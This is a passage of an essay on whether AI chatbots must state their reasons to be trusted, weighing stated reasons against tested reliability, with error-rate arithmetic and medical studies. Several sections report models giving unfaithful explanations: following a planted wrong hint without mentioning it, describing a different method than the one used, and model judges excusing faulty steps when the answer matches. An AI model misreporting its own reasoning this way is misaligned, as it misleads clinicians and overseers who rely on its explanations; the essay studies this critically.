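Feedback helps, but it varies a lot between jobs and can teach the wrong lesson. A doctor who saw only that asthmatic patients tend to survive pneumonia would learn what the neural network learned. Doctors avoid this mistake because they know these patients receive intensive care. Chatbots get feedback too, since training rewards correct answers and developers can correct mistakes that users report. This feedback may be worse than the nurse's, particularly in medicine, where developers seldom hear what happened to the patient.

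Accountability is harder to transfer. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason commits the speaker to defending it or taking it back. In November 2025 Muhammad, who wrote the paper, asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI companions. Claude opposed a ban, partly because companions can comfort lonely people. Muhammad then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found companions worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would conflict with its earlier answer, but treated the finding as hypothetical and never withdrew the claim about comfort. This was a single conversation, the finding was in fact hypothetical, and Muhammad concedes that people often fail the same standard. The paper's practical warning is more persuasive. If institutions accept a chatbot's explanations as justification, responsibility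 may shift away from the people who ought to bear it.

But a hospital or a developer can answer for a chatbot's mistakes whether or not the chatbot states its reasons. Accountability also gives patients grounds for trust only to the extent that it makes mistakes rarer, because a later penalty doesn't undo the harm. The reply therefore gives reasons why a nurse may deserve more trust than a chatbot with the same test scores, namely her training, her record and the institutions around her, but none of these requires her to state her hypotheses.

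Another difference is that people know roughly how other people go wrong. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body, and whose explanations might convince patients until they learned this. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources. The ratings were often similar, but the models' justifications drew on patterns in language, while the people's drew on facts and experience. If agreement on familiar cases comes from different methods, it may not extend to unfamiliar ones. However, the evidence for different methods comes from the models' own justifications, which may not reflect how they reached their ratings. Quattrociocchi's wider claim that models cannot represent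 truth at all goes well beyond this evidence.

### What a review of reasons can catch

An example shows how much stated reasons could help. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions about drug doses and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A pharmacist reads the reasons for each answer and flags the answers whose reasons look faulty. She flags 60 per cent of the wrong answers. She also flags 5 per cent of the right ones, because a right answer can come with poor reasons. The hospital uses only the answers she accepts.

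Now suppose the chatbot writes plausible but unfaithful reasons, so she flags only 10 per cent of the wrong answers. The table compares the two cases.

| | No review | She flags 60% of wrong answers | She flags 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 | 80 | 180 |
| Right answers accepted | 9,800 | 9,310 | 9,310 |
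| Errors among accepted answers | 2% | 0.85% | 1.9% |

In general, let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers she flags and $f$ the share of right answers she flags. The error rate among accepted answers is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

If $d$ equals $f$, this reduces to $e$, and the review achieves nothing. If the chatbot's mistakes come with such persuasive arguments that she flags them less often than its correct answers, the review raises the error rate. This is plausible, given the study by Kambhampati's group in which people accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning.

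The hospital could find out whether the reasons are informative or misleading by working out the flagged answers independently. About 20 per cent of those answers (120 of 610) would be wrong if the reasons are informative, but only about 4 per cent (20 of 510) if they are misleading. Without this check, the hospital might believe it had more than halved its errors when it had hardly reduced them.

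The formula has no term for reasons, so a second chatbot or a table of maximum doses would work just as well if it flagged the same shares of right and wrong answers.

### A stronger and a weaker claim

The stronger of the two claims this argument can support is that nobody should trust a system in high-stakes use unless it states its reasons. Vervoort and colleagues come close to this claim by calling explicit reasoning the only guarantee of reasonably flawless and justifiable AI. Like premise 3, the claim fails because tests, independent checks and the track records of tacit experts can all provide grounds for trust. Explicit reasoning is also not a guarantee, because a system can state a hypothesis that is false or that it didn't use.

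The weaker claim is that stated reasons give more grounds for trust. This is true whenever a reviewer can use them to flag wrong answers more often than right ones. Stated reasons are especially valuable where a system using a shortcut would pass every test anyone has thought of. Even if the weaker claim is true, a system with unstated reasoning may still warrant trust on other grounds.

Requiring stated reasons can also have drawbacks. In the pneumonia project, researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy on one set of patients to get a model that doctors could read and correct, and a less accurate model puts patients at risk too. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was more accurate than logistic regression and two methods that are hard to read. With chatbots, written steps usually make the answers to hard problems more accurate, so the main drawbacks for a hospital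 that asks for them are the extra computing time and the hours its staff spend reading.

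## The argument that emulation suffices

The critic whom Vervoort and colleagues imagine says that emulated reasoning is good enough, but gives no argument for it. The obvious argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When people use an answer, what matters is whether it is correct.
2. Testers can measure how often a system's answers are correct without knowing how it produces them.
3. So a system that reliably emulates reasoning is good enough.

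Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI came close to premise 1 when he told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than objecting to how they do it. Chess provides a precedent, since the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on brute-force search, which is not how people play.

### Reliability as justification

The philosophical version of this argument is reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains Alvin Goldman's 1979 proposal that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Sight, memory and good reasoning usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking do not. The believer doesn't have to understand the process, so a child who has never heard of retinas can be justified in believing there is a dog in the garden.

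Goldman thought the process that produces a belief matters to whether the belief is justified. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Arthur has justified beliefs from which a conclusion follows, but he believes the conclusion only because he wants it to be true. His belief is unjustified because wishful thinking is unreliable, and his good premises don't help because he didn't use them. By the same standard, a chatbot's valid explanation doesn't justify its answer if the chatbot didn't use that reasoning to reach it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59 would justify its answer if the method nearly always gave the right sum, even though Claude described a different method.

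In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour raised an objection using the example of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. Someone who trusts an untested chatbot is in a similar position, however good the chatbot is. A hospital that has tested its chatbot has the evidence of reliability that Norman lacks. The argument for emulation can therefore survive BonJour's objection, but only if premise 2 is true.

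Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply reliabilism to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses by a method nobody can follow. They argue that staff are justified in trusting its doses if it is reliable, and that staff can get evidence of its reliability by comparing its output with known results, checking that the output is not an artefact of the model, reviewing its past successes and failures, and consulting experts. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, makes the same case for machine learning across the sciences.

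Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. If a second program produces a heat map to show why the first one classified a mole as cancerous, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map. The same is true of a chatbot's stated reasons. But they are inconsistent about how much transparency matters. They first say that their approach doesn't require it, and later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

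Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because a theory implied that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

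Some writers have suggested that preferring interpretable medical AI to more accurate systems may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But this reply leaves open whether doctors would be justified in trusting a system they can't interpret.

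### Which cases count

Reliability is measured over a class of cases, and a single answer belongs to many classes, which philosophers call the generality problem. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process could be classed as perception, vision, or recognising a maple in good light, and each has its own error rate.

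Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the dose of an antibiotic for a child with kidney disease. The chatbot may be wrong on 1 in 20,000 dose questions overall, but on 1 in 20 of those about children with kidney disease. The nurse should care about the 1 in 20. But she can't just pick the narrowest class of questions, which contains only her own, because the chatbot's error rate on a single question is either 0 or 100 per cent.

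The philosopher Jack Lyons proposes defining the class by whatever affects the processing. Light affects how well people see, so it counts, but the colour of Smith's socks does not. Another philosopher, James Beebe, would choose the broadest class that nobody can split into groups with different error rates. For a chatbot, both proposals require finding out which details of a question affect the chatbot's accuracy. Testers can do this by experiment, but they first have to think of details to vary, which is easier if they know something about how the system works. Premise 2 is therefore only partly true. People can measure the error rate for a class without knowing the process, but they may not know which class to measure.

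Goldman replied that people judge reliability all the time without solving this problem. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, he can conclude that her technique is reliable even if he can't describe it. That seems right for shots like the ones he has watched, but he has learned little about how well she would shoot from much farther away.

The problem also arises in practice. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

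### How reliable an answer has to be

Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on an answer if it is right, and $L$ the loss if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the average gain from acting is $pB - (1-p)L$. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives an equivalent formula from Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to calculate how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. The table applies the formula to answers.

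| Loss divided by benefit | Answer must be right more than | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the time | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

A pub quiz might belong in the top row, but a question about a drug dose belongs in the bottom row or below it if a wrong answer could kill the patient and a right one would save only a few minutes.

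Defenders of emulation can point out that people make mistakes too. If the alternative to a chatbot is a colleague, and right and wrong answers have the same consequences whoever gives them, it is better to rely on whichever is right more often. A chatbot that is right 97 per cent of the time is then preferable to a colleague who is right 95 per cent of the time. But if the threshold for acting is 99 per cent, the comparison favours the chatbot only when someone has to act. When doing nothing is possible, nobody should act on either answer.

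The threshold also depends on how people weigh the consequences. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Suppose it reliably puts the risk at 20 per cent. One doctor thinks early treatment helps an infected baby nine times as much as unnecessary antibiotics harm an uninfected one. Her threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent, so she gives the antibiotics. Another doctor thinks the benefit is only three times the harm, so his threshold is 25 per cent and he waits. Both accept the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in the result is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient.

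### What an error-free record shows

Suppose a hospital can tolerate one wrong answer in 10,000. It asks a chatbot $n$ questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $e$ and the trials are independent, the probability of a perfect record is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce such a record 5 per cent of the time is given by

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

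After $n$ trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/$n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 error-free trials. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so the hospital would need about 47,000 trials. The true error rate may be much lower than the bound.

Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. Testing for generality therefore requires many cases from each subgroup. If only 30 of the hospital's 30,000 questions are about children with kidney disease, a perfect record shows only that the error rate for those children is probably below 1 in 10.

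Many tests of AI systems are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. The largest prompt set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a model that never failed on it could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 700. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect record on a set of 313 prompts 73 per cent of the time.

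A chatbot can answer 30,000 questions quickly, but someone has to know the right answers to mark the test. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to work out each one, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work.

Testers can avoid sampling if there are few enough questions to try them all. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. For the open model Qwen2.5-72B, the horizon for multiplication was about 42, so there were fewer than 2,000 products to check. A random sample of larger problems might have given a high average score and missed the errors. But the horizon can change with the wording of the prompt, so the paper advises using several prompts and taking the lowest result. The method also can't cover the questions a nurse might ask, because there are too many to try.

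### Changing cases, updates and shared errors

The rule of three assumes that the error rate is constant and that the trials are independent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined these assumptions for programs that control things like aircraft. Such a program might need a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish reliability at that level. Most uses of chatbots require much less reliability, but even a modest bound can fail in several ways.

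**Changing cases.** Suppose the chatbot makes mistakes only on questions about children with kidney disease. It gets 1 in 20 of these wrong, and they make up 1 in 1,000 test questions. Its overall error rate is then 1 in 20,000, which is well within the hospital's limit, and it has a 22 per cent chance of answering all 30,000 test questions correctly. If a children's kidney clinic then adopts the same chatbot, the chatbot's error rate there will be 1 in 20, because all the clinic's patients are children with kidney disease.

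Test questions can also be too similar to the training text. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three maths problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The second model may solve the next problem just by completing a familiar pattern, so its score would be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar problems.

An error-free record applies to the model version that produced it. If a hospital has 30,000 error-free answers from an old model and 3,000 from its replacement, the bound on the new model's error rate is 1 in 1,000, unless there is some other reason to think the new model is at least as good as the old one.

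Engineers have tried to avoid starting again by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they fix it. In data that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to be safe enough for the ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years. Extrapolation may be even less reliable for a language model, because further training can change answers unrelated to the mistake it was meant to correct.

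Reliabilists have a similar difficulty, which the encyclopedia calls the temporality problem. Weather forecasts are more reliable than they were twenty years ago, so how justified someone is in believing a forecast depends on which years are used to measure reliability. The encyclopedia says that reliabilists have paid little attention to this problem.

A test with 300 questions, each worded in 100 ways, has 30,000 items. But if the chatbot gets either every wording of a question right or every wording wrong, the test amounts to only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

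Shared errors also limit the benefit of taking a majority vote among several systems. If three systems are each wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on about 0.03 per cent of questions. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the figure is 1 per cent, and the vote is no more accurate than a single system.

Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, although software engineers once hoped they would fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of a single chatbot have the same weights, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently.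 A mistake about a rare combination of drugs could therefore recur in every hospital that has the chatbot, whereas human doctors would probably not all make the same mistake.

### Answers that someone can check

These problems matter little if someone can check each answer before anyone relies on it. Suppose a system finds a correct proof only once in 100 attempts, but a program can check each attempt in a second. The system is unreliable, but it will still produce a proof that people can trust after about 100 attempts on average.

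Lean is a program of this kind. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a well-known conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Someone can accept the Lean proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust Lean and the people who confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. That confirmation is necessary because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

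People still have work to do after a computer has checked a proof. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

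Without a formal check, readers have to find the errors themselves. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4 per cent of the total, but this figure leaves out any errors not found by the next day. The errors also did little harm because the manuscripts could be withdrawn, which is not true of an injection a nurse has already given.

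Laboratories can check AlphaFold's predicted protein structures by experiment, but this can take months, so biologists often rely on AlphaFold's record. They have good reasons to. Its developers could test it on many known structures. In a 2020 competition, it did very well on structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, so it could not have copied the answers. It gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and the physics of proteins doesn't change from year to year. Researchers can also run an experiment before doing anything dangerous with a prediction.

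A medical chatbot has few of these advantages. It answers many kinds of questions, often about cases where nobody will ever know the best answer. AlphaFold shows that people can reasonably trust a system without understanding its process, but it is not evidence that they should trust a chatbot with a similar score.

### When the checker is another model

For questions that Lean can't handle, a second model is a much cheaper checker than a pharmacist, but it will miss an error if it gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong, and a second model works out each answer for itself and also gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about four questions. If half of their errors are on the same questions, both will be wrong on 100.

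A model can also check the reasoning instead of just the answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports how well models do this when the final answer is right. The researchers took correct solutions to maths problems and spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways: they removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. They kept the final answer and asked models and people to grade the result. The table shows how often each grader recognised that these solutions were flawed.

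| Grader | Flawed solutions recognised |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |

Each of the nine models in the study could solve at least 94 per cent of the original problems and recognised at least 97 per cent of flawed solutions when the final answer was also wrong. The comparison with people is rough, because the 195 participants graded only the easier problems. People were also close to chance when a step was missing, and graders can reasonably disagree about how large a gap must be to count as a flaw.

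In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that he has 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. The solution did mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, so the grade was generous but not absurd.

The strongest evidence that the right answer biased the verdicts comes from an intervention on four open models. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted. Without changing the text, they replaced the model's activations at the final answer with those from a copy of the solution in which the answer was one too high. The model reversed its verdict in 52 to 86 per cent of cases. Models often seem to solve the problem themselves, see that the answer matches, and then overlook or excuse the faulty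 steps.

This may do little harm if a hospital only wants to know whether a particular answer is right, since solving the problem again is a sensible way to check it. But it is a serious weakness if the hospital wants to find out whether the chatbot is using a bad rule. Such a judge tends to miss a bad rule that happens to give the right answer in the case being checked, and the rule may give a wrong answer later.

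A model that checks its own work raises a further problem, similar to a puzzle about reliabilism. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full," she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and after many such successes she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because her only evidence about the tank came from the gauge. One diagnosis in the encyclopedia is that her method could never have produced evidence against the gauge. A developer has a similar problem when measuring a chatbot's accuracy with a judge that shares its mistakes. The remedy is to test the judge on answers and arguments that people have already shown to be wrong, including bad arguments for right answers.

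### When a reliable emulation is good enough

A reliable emulation of reasoning is good enough if an independent check, made before anyone acts, brings the error rate low enough for the stakes. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, and a pharmacist can for some doses. It then doesn't matter whether the system reasons, though it still matters how many answers the checker has to reject.

Without such a check, the emulation is good enough only if testing has shown a low enough error rate. The tests must use the version people will use and include enough independent cases, with enough questions from every group for which the error rate might differ. Someone must also keep watching for changes in the questions people ask. Even then, copies of the system may all make the same mistake, so an error that is acceptable in one hospital may be unacceptable if it happens in a thousand at once.

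These conditions are realistic for moderate stakes. Suppose a hospital divides its patients into 20 groups and can tolerate an error rate of 1 in 100 in each. It needs about 300 error-free answers per group, or 6,000 in all, which a pharmacist could check in 500 hours. If it can tolerate only 1 in 10,000, it needs 600,000 error-free answers and 50,000 hours of checking, and it may have to start again when the developer updates the model. At that level, testing alone is rarely practical, and the hospital needs a way to catch mistakes in individual answers. It can review the chatbot's stated reasons, if it has measured how many mistakes the review catches.

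## What medicine and law require and what happens there

Doctors often have to act before anyone can find out whether an answer is right. A clinic has to decide whether to send a patient with chest pain to hospital before it knows whether she will collapse. Medicine is therefore a hard test for both arguments. Reviewing a chatbot's reasons catches mistakes only if the reasons differ between right and wrong answers, and a test score is useful only if it predicts how real patients will fare. Some legal rules also give people a right to reasons even when the decision was accurate.

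### Right diagnoses with faulty reasons

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with vision on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz for doctors. The model had to describe each image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason its way to one of the listed answers. It got 81.6 per cent right. Nine physicians, each answering questions in their own specialty without looking anything up, got 77.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they could look things up, they got 95.2 per cent.

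The physicians then marked the model's reasons and found a flaw in at least one part for 35.5 per cent of its correct answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2 per cent of these answers, the reasoning in 12.4 per cent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 per cent. In one case, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not realise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

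This is the ice cube problem on a larger scale, with a model that is now obsolete. Only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. Nobody marked the physicians' own reasons, so there is no human rate to compare with the 35.5 per cent.

### Whether the reasons depend on the patient

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models use the reasons they give. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a sign that most of the steps did not drive the answer.

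But this kind of deletion removes a fact from the question rather than a step from the reasoning, and exam questions often contain more clues than are needed to answer them. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited immune disorder. After the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the hair and blood cells remained and the next sentence mentioned the infections again, so a good doctor would have kept the same diagnosis.

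Deletions lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 92 to 90 per cent, although Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions helped the models more often than they hurt them. Their claim compares two rates with different bases. Deletions made 5 per cent of ChatGPT's right answers wrong and corrected 31 per cent of its wrong ones, but it had started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones per 100 questions. Deletions therefore made about 4.6 answers per 100 questions wrong and corrected about 2.5.

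The hint test gives stronger evidence of unfaithful reasons. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, Claude chose that option 80 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 74 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, and the other two models' almost never did. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not its explanation mentioned it. The models may have treated the hint as an instruction, but a doctor who types in a mistaken hunch still needs to know whether it decided the answer.

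In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' short answers to 30 health questions from a Reddit forum, without knowing which model wrote each answer. On a five-point scale, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. They also rated ChatGPT's answers the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and saw little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate. These patterns are tentative because there were so few raters, and the ratings measure how good an answer looks, since nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it.

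Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, instead changed the patients described in exam questions, by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding, or altering their age or sex. In 73 per cent of cases, the model's written reasoning did not mention the new detail and its answer stayed the same. That figure covers 11 open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

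Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found it still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. Reasoning can also leave out an irrelevant change of age without being unfaithful. But some of the reasoning was about the wrong case. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness. Llama 3.1 8B still explained how to treat the acute form, so a doctor reading its explanation would be reviewing reasoning about an illness her patient doesn't have.

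### Familiar questions with one change

Leading models now answer nearly all ordinary medical exam questions correctly. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. The argument for emulation relies on track records like this, so it matters whether the scores hold up when the questions change.

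Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the questions. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1's score falling from 93 to 84 per cent and o3-mini's from 96 to 79. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 81 to 43 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

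Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That is likely, but the new questions are also harder. A test-taker who recognises "reassurance" as the right response can stop there, but has to reject every other option before choosing "none". No people took the test, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects the extra difficulty. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) compares models with five physicians, who averaged 66 per cent on its questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent.

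Later models still have trouble when a patient's story conflicts with the evidence. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases, first in a tidy version and then in a messier one. In one case, blood tests suggested liver disease caused by alcohol, but in the messier version the patient insisted that he didn't drink. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis from the tidy version but dropped it when the denial was added.

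Across 40 cases with such contradictions, GPT-5 reversed 27 per cent of the judgments it had got right. Qwen3-Max reversed 15 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 10 per cent and DeepSeek 6 per cent. GPT-5's figure comes from only nine reversals, so its exact rate is uncertain. A small Qwen model's rate rose from 27 to 50 per cent after extra medical training. A hospital could not have predicted these differences from the tidy cases, where five of the seven models got 39 out of 40 right on a test of which problem is most urgent.

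Models also reason from false information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites research in which prompts included an invented laboratory result, physical sign or diagnosis. The models based their reasoning on it in 50 to 82 per cent of cases.

### Triage advice that contradicts its explanation

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per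 cent), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

Its explanations sometimes included evidence against its advice. For a man with a severe asthma attack, its explanation described his raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but its advice was to wait, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A doctor who read that explanation could overrule the advice, but a patient might not know which of the two signs matters more.

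Irrelevant details also changed ChatGPT Health's behaviour. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, it displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal blood test results, the banner never appeared.

The 52 per cent figure comes from 64 responses to four cases, which covered only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas.

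The rate also depends on how testers ask for the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the models rated the four emergency cases as less urgent than an emergency.

| How the case was written | How the model answered | Emergencies rated too low |
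|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own words | A single letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as an error told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and many added when to go straight to the emergency department. The scoring system had no level for same-day care, so it counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed some of the answers thought the advice was appropriate for the asthma case without test results, and did not agree that the case was a clear emergency.

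In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter. The model wrote a new response for each format, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. But a hospital that tests a chatbot with multiple-choice answers may learn little about the advice the chatbot will give patients in free text.

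### The hypothesis nobody stated

Some of these errors may come from an unstated value judgment rather than poor medical knowledge. As with antibiotics for a premature baby, the threshold for acting depends on how someone weighs the two possible mistakes. If missing an emergency is $r$ times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, a patient should go when the probability of an emergency is above $1/(1+r)$. This threshold is about 17 per cent if $r$ is 5 and 9 per cent if $r$ is 10.

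Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They compared the two to estimate the $r$ that each model behaved as if it used. They tested GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, along with GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. All four ranked the cases by urgency well, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

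When GPT-5-mini was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The default relative weight of these two errors, $r$, differed between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that does not specify $r$ therefore uses the model's default.

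This supports the demand for stated hypotheses, but the hospital can state the hypothesis itself and test whether the model's recommendations follow it, rather than extract one from the model and hope that the report is faithful. GPT-5.4 followed the stated values closely, whereas Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's results, because it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues could not test the product itself.

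Newer models seem to do better at triage, though each test uses different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compared three chatbots on respiratory questions. Fifty of each chatbot's responses were about high-risk patients.

| Model | Named every warning sign | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 44 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
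| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
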